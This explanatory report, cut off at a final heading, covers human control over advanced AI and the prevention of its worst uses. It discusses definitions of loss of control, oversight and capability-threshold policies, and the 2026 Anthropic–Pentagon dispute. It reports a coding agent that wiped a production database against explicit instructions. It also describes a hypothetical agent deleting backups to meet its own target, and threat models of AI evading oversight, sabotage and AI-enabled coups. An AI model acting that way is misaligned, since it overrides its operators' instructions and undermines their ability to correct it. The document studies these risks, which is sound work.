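# Keeping human control over advanced AI and preventing its worst uses

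## What it means to control an AI system

Human control over an AI system is people's ability to set its purpose, redirect it and stop it, with the results they intend. Developers, businesses and governments try to keep that ability as AI systems grow more capable. They also try to prevent misuse, which is a person's use of an AI system to do harm, especially where the harm could be catastrophic. Both efforts focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

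A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Training sets these numbers, so nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, and developers cannot fully predict it. Many businesses now use models in agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. Unlike a chatbot's bad answer, an agent's mistake can have effects before anyone acts on it.

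A hypothetical retailer lets an AI agent manage its servers. The agent adds machines when traffic rises, installs updates, deletes old files and restarts whatever crashes, taking several hundred actions a night. An engineer on duty can see these actions listed on a screen, but whether the retailer controls the agent depends on much more than that list.

### Where the "control problem" came from

In 1872, before there were computers, Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* raised the prospect of machines overtaking people. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Alan Turing cited the novel the one time he wrote about machines taking control. Two other founders of the field, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, had similar concerns. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the name "control problem" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked how the builders of a machine far more intelligent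 than themselves could make sure it served their aims, and he sorted the answers into limiting what the machine can do and shaping what it is motivated to do.

Computer scientist Stuart Russell put "the problem of control" in the subtitle of *Human Compatible* (2019). He saw the central difficulty as matching a machine's objectives to human values. In his account, the machine only has to be "sufficiently capable" and need not be smarter than people, which brings the problem much closer to systems that businesses already run.

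### Control as setting goals and reaching them

Much of the later literature describes the loss of control without first defining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts by defining it: an entity, which may be a person, a firm or humanity as a whole, is in control when it can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Winning the lottery does not count as such a goal, because nobody can do it reliably, and neither does having the sun rise tomorrow, because it will rise whatever anyone does.

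One way to define control is to separate the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach it, and to write control as a function f(g, s) that returns yes or no for a goal g and a system s. Control then depends on the goal as well as the system. For example, a retailer may have control over keeping its shop online but not over keeping its customer records safe, even if one of those goals serves the other.

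Control in this sense has four requirements. The entity must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. For example, a retailer that told its agent in spring to cut hosting costs must be able to tell it in November to put the Christmas rush first. The entity also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs enough capacity to respond to whatever happens around it, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety in 1956. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks this capacity, and so does one engineer facing several hundred changes a night. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. An agent that deletes backups to lower the storage bill meets its own target but harms the company.

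The loop can fail at any point. Sensing fails if the engineer's screen shows how busy the machines are but omits deletions or shows them an hour late. Deciding can fail through overload; Chin and colleagues give the example of a paramedic who finds several critical patients and cannot choose where to begin. Even if the engineer decides correctly, her command may arrive after the deletion has finished or reach only one of the machines on which the agent runs.

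Tighter limits usually make the agent less useful. The retailer bought it because it reacts faster and in more ways than the staff can, and most rules that hold it to the company's goals also restrict how it can react. Chin and colleagues see this tension as inherent in any arrangement where one entity works through another, and give the example of a shepherd who controls a flock without controlling each sheep.

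The breadth of the account is also its weakness. Chin and colleagues judge control by whether people still get what they want, so a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control even though no AI system has gained any. They point out that, on this reading, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. The account may suit a whole society, but it is too broad for deciding when to shut down a server agent, which requires considering the AI system itself. That narrower problem can still use the account's idea that choosing the goal, and being able to change it, is as much a part of control as the off switch.

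### Watching is not controlling

Human oversight, which laws and company policies often treat as equivalent to control, means watching and reviewing what a system does. It gives control only if the reviewer can also change the outcome. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes the two by timing and function. Control operates before or during use and prevents failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or is part of management and policy, and is meant to find failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. When oversight does prevent harm, as when an alarm prompts a person to intervene, it works through a control that someone had already built.

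One definition of control, taken from management research, is the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". If the retailer's engineer has a read-only screen, she has none of that capacity. She can watch the backups disappear and report it afterward, but she can't intervene.

Suppose the retailer gives her a stop button. It would help her less than one might expect. The screen shows that the agent copied forty files to a new location and removed the originals, which could be routine tidying or the start of a disaster. To tell which, she would have to know the agent's instructions, what normally follows such a step and how the system responds when conditions change. Manheim and Homewood treat this kind of understanding as a precondition of meaningful oversight. Without it, she will either press the button at every oddity until her manager tells her to leave it alone,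 or wait until customers complain. Pressing it may also do damage, since an agent that halts halfway through moving files can leave the shop in a worse state than one that finishes.

Requiring a person's approval for each action does not necessarily give that person control. Manheim and Homewood warn that people in such a "human in the loop" arrangement sometimes approve actions only as a formality, in a process that was not designed to take their judgement into account. A car's fuel injector, by contrast, works too fast for anyone to supervise, yet it is under control because engineers understand the whole device and can set its limits in advance. Nobody can list beforehand every situation that an AI agent will meet on a company's servers, so some human judgement is needed during operation, even if it is imperfect.

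### Meaningful human control

The debate over autonomous weapons faced the same difficulty earlier. Campaigners argued that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force, and many states adopted the phrase, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it required. Having a person present was clearly not enough, and critics gave the example of an operator whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

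In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered a theory with two necessary conditions for such control. They adapted it from work on free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend, so that it would have acted differently had the reasons or the facts been different. They illustrate the failure with an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well. Researchers found that it did so by detecting snow in the background. Past success is therefore weak evidence that a system meets the condition. For a whole year, the retailer's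 agent might spare every file that the company must keep for a lawsuit, only because the agent deletes only old files and those files were all recent. When a lawsuit concerns old files, the agent will delete them. By the tracking condition, the agent was already out of control during the year it spared the recent files.

Tracing requires that what the system does can be followed back to at least one human in the chain of design and use. That person need not be in control when things go wrong. Drunk drivers are responsible for a crash they were in no state to avoid, because they chose to drink. Responsibility can also move away from the operator. If the retailer gave its engineer a log that nobody could have understood, the failure traces back to whoever set up her job, or to the designers who made the agent impossible to check.

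Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can meet both conditions and still serve bad ends. They also leave open whose reasons the system should track, which is a harder problem in practice. Tracking a designer's or legislator's reasons may be enough even if the system does not track the operator's, so an agent could follow its developer's rules against the wishes of the engineer on duty and still count as being under meaningful human control.

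### What counts as losing it

Control has several parts, so people can lose some of it and keep the rest. The leading definitions of loss of control differ on how much people must lose. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the lowest threshold. It lists the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that month.

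The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts, uses "loss of control" only for cases where one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition's wording, "no clear path to regaining control", left it unclear whether the term applied when recovery was very hard but possible. The new wording includes such cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase and covers both systems that actively undermine control and people who passively cede it. The International AI Safety Report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind.

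A 2025 consensus statement by scientists and company experts at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai also defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control. The definition does not depend on whether people can regain control, but it does require the systems to be "posing catastrophic and existential risks". The statement was signed in the same season as Shanghai's World AI Conference. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reported that a scientist who had briefed China's Politburo warned there of loss of control through recursive self-improvement, a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems.

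Whether an incident counts as a loss of control can depend on the definition, as when a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) observe that a literal reading of the EU Code covers this incident, since the user could not reliably direct the system. The International AI Safety Report's definition does not, because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such minor incidents, since the Code requires systemic risks to have a significant impact on the EU market. They worry that officials will stop listening after too many false alarms if every misbehaving agent counts as a loss of control, and will miss warnings if only extinction counts.

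### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues therefore propose degrees of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They rated each scenario by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), using economic cost as a proxy for both.

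| Degree | What it covers | Boundary | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | Between the two boundaries | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, notably human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. The Playbook adjusts this figure for inflation. The wiped database is a deviation, as is almost anything an agent could do to one retailer. If similar agents ran the servers of many hospitals and ports and resisted removal for weeks, that would be a bounded loss. Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control, though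 they allow that some may be early warnings.

The scheme is useful for sorting events, but its measurements cover only twelve scenarios. Stix and colleagues also use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show a harm that is minor but permanent, or severe but brief. This limitation matters most for the top category. As *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes, people could permanently lose control without dying out, and humanity might instead be marginalised indefinitely. That outcome would be as persistent as extinction but less severe, and the Playbook leaves gradual disempowerment out of its scope. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has its own graded scale, which places failed corrective measures and harm at scale at level 5, and it predicts that control will most likely be lost gradually. If that is right, the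 point at which control is lost may be hard to identify even in hindsight.

### Misuse, and who holds which part of control

When an AI system is misused, somebody still controls it. If a thief gets hold of the retailer's agent and has it copy the customer records, the retailer has lost control and the thief has gained it. This is why Chin and colleagues insist on asking who is in control before asking whether control exists. The theft is not a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires that the agent be outside *anyone's* control. Checks on who may give orders help against the thief but do little against an agent that goes wrong under legitimate orders.

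Misuse and loss of control can overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says someone might deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be freer. That begins as misuse and, if it succeeds, leaves nobody in control, not even the instigator.

Severe loss of control would require an AI system to have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity, according to the same report. Different parties influence these conditions. The developer shapes capabilities and propensities through training. It can also retrain or withdraw a model, but once it has published the weights, anyone with a copy can keep running and changing them. The business that deploys an agent chooses where to put it and what it may read, change, spend or connect to. The user sets the immediate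 task. The state makes rules for all of them, and governments increasingly describe control of AI as their responsibility. Xi Jinping called in 2026 for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control", in a speech that MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes.

None of these parties can detect a problem, decide what to do and intervene entirely on its own. The developer can change the model but does not ordinarily see the retailer's servers. The retailer can see them and cut the agent's permissions, but it cannot retrain a model it rents. The engineer on the night shift may be the first to notice a problem but has the least power to correct it. A government can order all of them to act once one of them has told it what happened.

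## Deciding which uses to rule out

Legislators and developers cannot guard against every harm from AI equally, so they name the outcomes and uses they consider worst and apply their strictest precautions to those. Most of their lists include weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks. The lists differ on much else, including whether they apply to government users.

### What the lists contain

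The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), specifies four "systemic risks" that developers who sign it must assess in their most capable models. One is loss of control. Another is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents by making such weapons much easier to obtain or much more damaging. A third is cyber offence, where a model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks much easier to carry out or much more damaging. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The Code doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for any of the four.

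The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier models, does give figures. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
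- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's conditions for a catastrophic risk exclude a cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step with a model's help, although such an attack could be a systemic risk under the EU Code. They also exclude a fraud that takes $1 billion from a million people in a million separate incidents. The figures were negotiated, and a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gave the threshold as 100 people.

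The EU's AI Act, the law that the Code helps developers follow, also bans some uses outright. Article 5, as legislators adopted it in 2024, prohibits social scoring, manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and the exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty. It also forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone, scraping faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and inferring people's race or politics from biometric data. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a trafficking victim or stopping an imminent attack. A small firm with a cheap system could break most of these rules without physically hurting anyone.

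Developers' usage policies contain the longest lists of prohibited uses. In their 2025 versions, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all banned weapons development, attacks on computer systems and sexual material involving children, along with everyday wrongs such as fraud and harassment. A usage policy is part of a contract, so a company can set different terms for different customers. Anthropic let defence customers use its Claude models for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

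| List | What it names | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Four broad risks from the most capable models | Harms that weaker models can do equally well |
| SB 53 | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, through three kinds of conduct | Lawful activity of the federal government; information already public |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Particular practices, whatever the model | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
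| Usage policies | Many uses, from weapons to harassment | Whatever the developer agrees to allow a particular customer |

### Reasons for putting something on a list

Severity is the obvious test, and the only one that SB 53 quantifies. The EU Code also gives a risk more weight if it can materialise faster than anyone can respond, if it sets off other risks, if a few people can cause it, or if the damage is "difficult or impossible to reverse". An engineered epidemic would meet all of these criteria. A biased hiring tool may wrong more people than many of the disasters on the lists, but an employer can switch it off and a court can order compensation.

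Another test is how much AI adds to what people could already do. If any library holds the same information, stopping a model from giving it annoys honest users without making anyone safer. SB 53 therefore excludes risks from information that the public can already get in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. If other AI models counted as sources, a developer could excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's, and the least careful company would set the standard for everyone.

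The test is harder to apply than it looks, because a model may help a great deal while adding very little information. It can collect scattered facts, explain them to a beginner and find the mistake in a failed attempt. The statute leaves open whether a hundred separate articles are "substantially similar" to this kind of tutoring. Legislators can also require a closer causal link. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, contrasted the law with New York's RAISE bill, which at the time required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A model's contribution to an attack might meet California's standard but not New York's.

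It also matters whether anyone can check that people are obeying a ban. Live facial recognition needs cameras and contracts, which journalists and auditors can find, but outsiders can't see a question typed into a model on a classified network. The district court found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, that the company could not enforce them technically, and that it could not directly see what the military did with Claude. A whistleblower or a judge can still cite a ban that no one can check, but such a ban relies heavily on the user's honesty.

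### Banning a use, a capability or an outcome

A ban on a use forbids people to do something with a system, as Article 5 and the usage policies do. A ban on a capability forbids a model to offer some ability to anyone. A ban on an outcome forbids a result, such as a mass-casualty attack, and leaves developers to work out how to avoid it. The EU Code and SB 53 both start from outcomes, but they require developers to assess and manage the risk rather than simply prohibiting the outcomes.

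The choice matters most for dual-use knowledge, which can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Suppose a virologist at a public health institute asks a model which mutations are most likely to let a circulating flu strain escape this year's vaccine. She needs the answer to prepare next year's vaccine, but someone else could use it to make the virus more dangerous.

A ban on using the model for weapons development allows a virologist's research request and forbids a request from someone who wants to build a weapon. But the two requests may be identical, and the person building a weapon can claim to be a virologist. The ban is of some use after misuse, since the model's developer can close the person's account and the police can use the record as evidence. It does little to prevent misuse unless someone verifies who is asking.

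A ban on the capability stops both of them. The institute must then manage without the model or find a specialised tool, and in a bad flu season the delay could lead to deaths. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar but milder problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. According to the district court's order, Anthropic worked with the government and its own partners to make the model suitable for the agency's mission. In effect, they replaced a limit on everyone with one that depended on the user.

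A ban on the outcome doesn't stop either request when it is made. It can work before release, if it makes the developer estimate how much its model could contribute to an outbreak, or after an outbreak, when investigators look for someone to hold responsible. By then the victims are dead, and investigators may be unable to trace the virus back to a conversation. Under SB 53's definition, the model's answer might not count if a journal had already published a similar list of mutations.

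Outcomes help in deciding what matters, but they are a poor basis for answering an individual request. The choice between a blanket refusal and a ban on misuse depends on how many honest people need the ability and whether anyone can identify them. A blanket refusal makes sense where almost nobody has a legitimate need and one successful misuse would be disastrous. Flu research has thousands of legitimate users, most of them with an employer who can vouch for them, so a ban on misuse combined with an identity check blocks much less legitimate work than a blanket refusal would.

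### The complaint about present harms

Critics of catastrophe-centred lists object that these lists direct attention to disasters that have not happened, while AI systems already discriminate against job applicants, lead police to the wrong suspect and produce fake sexual images of real people. Under SB 53, for example, a model could generate such images of ten thousand schoolchildren without creating a "catastrophic risk", because no one would have died or lost property.

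Defenders can answer that no single list has to cover every harm. Article 5 deals with several present harms, and discrimination and fraud were already illegal before AI. The EU Code also directs developers to look beyond its four named risks, and its examples include discrimination, privacy, public mental health, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Catastrophes need their own rules because the usual method, in which victims sue and the law improves, works only if there is a later chance to apply the improved law.

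That answer is correct but incomplete, because the Code's longer list is weaker than it appears. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Making fake intimate images doesn't require those capabilities, so a developer could consider the risk and then reasonably leave it out. People harmed by such images must rely on other laws, and the complaint is justified wherever those laws are missing or unenforced.

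Some harms also don't fit the division between present and catastrophic. Surveillance affects people now and could help end a democracy later. The Code lists concentration of power as an example of a risk, but not among the four risks that developers must always assess. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity, and the AI Act excludes national security. All three are therefore weakest when the user is a state.

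### Weapons, nuclear launch and surveillance

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. The United States does not ban such weapons. The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing and, for many such systems, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. "Appropriate" can mean very little judgement when a weapon is defending against incoming missiles. The directive is Pentagon policy, so the department's leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress.

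A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Many of the states favour prohibiting systems that people cannot adequately control and regulating the rest. The group was to agree on the elements of an instrument in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged states to conclude a binding ban by the same year. But the talks work by consensus, and the United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty.

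States have found it easier to agree about nuclear launch. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a month later the US Congress put a similar principle into its annual defence act. A nuclear war would be catastrophic and largely irreversible, and no leader wants a machine to start one. But neither government lets the other inspect its command system. The principle also covers only the decision to use the weapons. A president with ten minutes to act on an AI system's warning of attack would formally be in control but would have little chance to question the warning.

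AI changes how much surveillance existing law permits in practice. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little. Analysts could always have combined them to follow a few people, but only AI makes it practical to build a full picture of everybody's life. If uses are judged by what AI adds, such surveillance belongs on a list of worst uses even though every record was already for sale. SB 53's exclusion for public information would favor leaving it off.

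### AI and the seizure of power

People who try to seize or keep power unlawfully have needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and many attempts have failed when those people refused. The 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar at the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work. A leader might have AI systems built to obey only him, insert hidden loyalties into systems others rely on, or restrict the most capable models to a small circle.

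A ban on using AI to bring about one-party rule is awkward because the person it is meant to restrain may also interpret the law. A legislature can make many steps towards one-party rule lawful, and SB 53 exempts "lawful activity".

Private companies can gather this kind of power too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer in August 2026 that he feared a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he thinks this could happen if fear of AI escaping human control persuades people to give up liberty for safety. Altman runs one of these companies and was arguing against a rival's call for regulation. His worry still deserves an answer, because whoever decides which uses of a powerful model to forbid has power over everyone who depends on it, including an elected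 government.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

That problem led to a lawsuit in 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had nevertheless given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it had not identified any supply chain risk in Anthropic's products before March 2026.

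In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. In January Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include similar wording. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth said, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

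Amodei refused on 26 February. *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (Fortune, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the Pentagon's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the two uses. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He then formally designated Anthropic under two procurement laws that let the government exclude suppliers that endanger its systems.

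#### The government's case

Hegseth argued that the military answers to elected leaders and the law, and that a company should not have a veto over its operations. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael raised the concern that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He wrote that this risk had grown during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed an approval role in operations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the approval role, he later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time for any exception to its limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's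 *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

By May the government's argument relied mainly on trust. Its lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

#### Anthropic's case

Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and said that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical for defence. He objected that current models are not reliable enough to choose targets, and had offered to help improve them. He also argued that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough.

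The company also denied that it could interfere. Once the military installs Claude, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to the operation abroad, and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that dislikes a model can decline to buy it, as Bloomberg reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

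Anthropic could not interfere, which makes the fear of sudden sabotage hard to believe. That also means the disputed limits were only promises, which the Pentagon could have broken without the company knowing. The dispute was much more about who has the right to set the rule than about what either side could physically prevent.

#### What the courts decided

The case went to two courts because it involved two laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court in San Francisco suspended the measures in the spring and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in her court concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no evidence of such a risk.

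Lin relied heavily on the government's own behaviour. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to treat it as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin stressed that the department was still free to choose another supplier.

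The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was less sympathetic. In April it refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed what it called a contained financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military supplies during a conflict, the news site MeriTalk reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

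The majority relied on a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. It held that good intentions made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges answered the argument that Anthropic cannot alter an installed model by saying that the company shapes each new version through training and that the military cannot keep using old ones. They also found no retaliation, because in their view the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, regardless of what it thought of the company's opinions.

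The point about new versions is correct, but it applies to every AI developer. Anthropic was different because it had openly refused two uses. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor that honestly enforces limits the government dislikes. Bot Mutiny quotes her warning that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the label.

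Two rulings are therefore in force. The D.C. Circuit's decision keeps Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin's decision blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny reported in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to a rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

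Neither court ruled on whether AI should choose targets or assemble files on Americans. Amodei said in a February interview that he wants Congress to settle such questions (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). In the meantime, a developer that refuses a use withholds only its own model. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and within hours of the break OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

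## Setting the thresholds that trigger action

A developer that wants to prevent a mass-casualty attack needs to know when its model can contribute to one. Many developers therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protections. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed company policies based on such thresholds in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve such policies.

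### From an outcome to a threshold

Setting a threshold starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, with what resources and by what route. For a biological attack, the attackers might be a few people with undergraduate science degrees and little money. Analysts ask where along the route such people would get stuck. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the route into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent, and the company's tests include troubleshooting laboratory work. A model that recites textbook facts makes little difference to people whose experiments keep failing, so the threshold has to describe help with the step that stops them.

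Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Judging how much a model helps requires a baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. If developers compared each model only with the one before it, each increase in help might look too small to matter.

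The protections needed depend on how attackers would get the model's help. Filters and identity checks work against people who use the model through its ordinary interface, but not against people who steal the weights. Anthropic's other biological threshold concerns a well-funded team that could design a new weapon if it only had a specialist with rare expertise, which perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. Such a team might also be able to steal the weights, so Anthropic recommends much stronger security once a model reaches this threshold.

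OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks nuclear weapons less closely than biological ones, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings.

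Models can also improve between tests. Google DeepMind therefore sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, to leave time to prepare.

### Three frameworks compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Biology and chemistry | Significant help to people with basic training; separately, a substitute for rare experts in designing new weapons | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or does all the work without people | Help to people with low or medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
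| Cyber | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Replaces all research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: like giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI progress accelerates substantially; separately, AI can replace any Google team that improves AI |
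| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that can access sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Google DeepMind's applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

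OpenAI attaches the clearest consequences to its thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold in biology or cyber needs safeguards before release and tighter security during development. A model that reaches High in AI research needs only the tighter security. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, and under the framework OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard.

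Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its main thresholds. It also recommends security levels for the model's weights, based on a scale from the research institute RAND that rises from 1 to 5 with the strength of the attacker. It recommends a little more than level 2 for weapons, cyber and manipulation, level 3 for accelerated AI research, and level 4 for automated AI research. The company may accept a lower level if its security matches what others apply to similar models.

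Anthropic separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers don't. If AI can automate Anthropic's research, the company promises to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It recommends that every developer at that stage be able to stop even its own chief executive from misusing a model.

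In all three companies, insiders decide whether their own model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Google DeepMind does not name the people responsible for the decision, and a review called *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the new governance section thin. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

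### What the companies loosened and tightened

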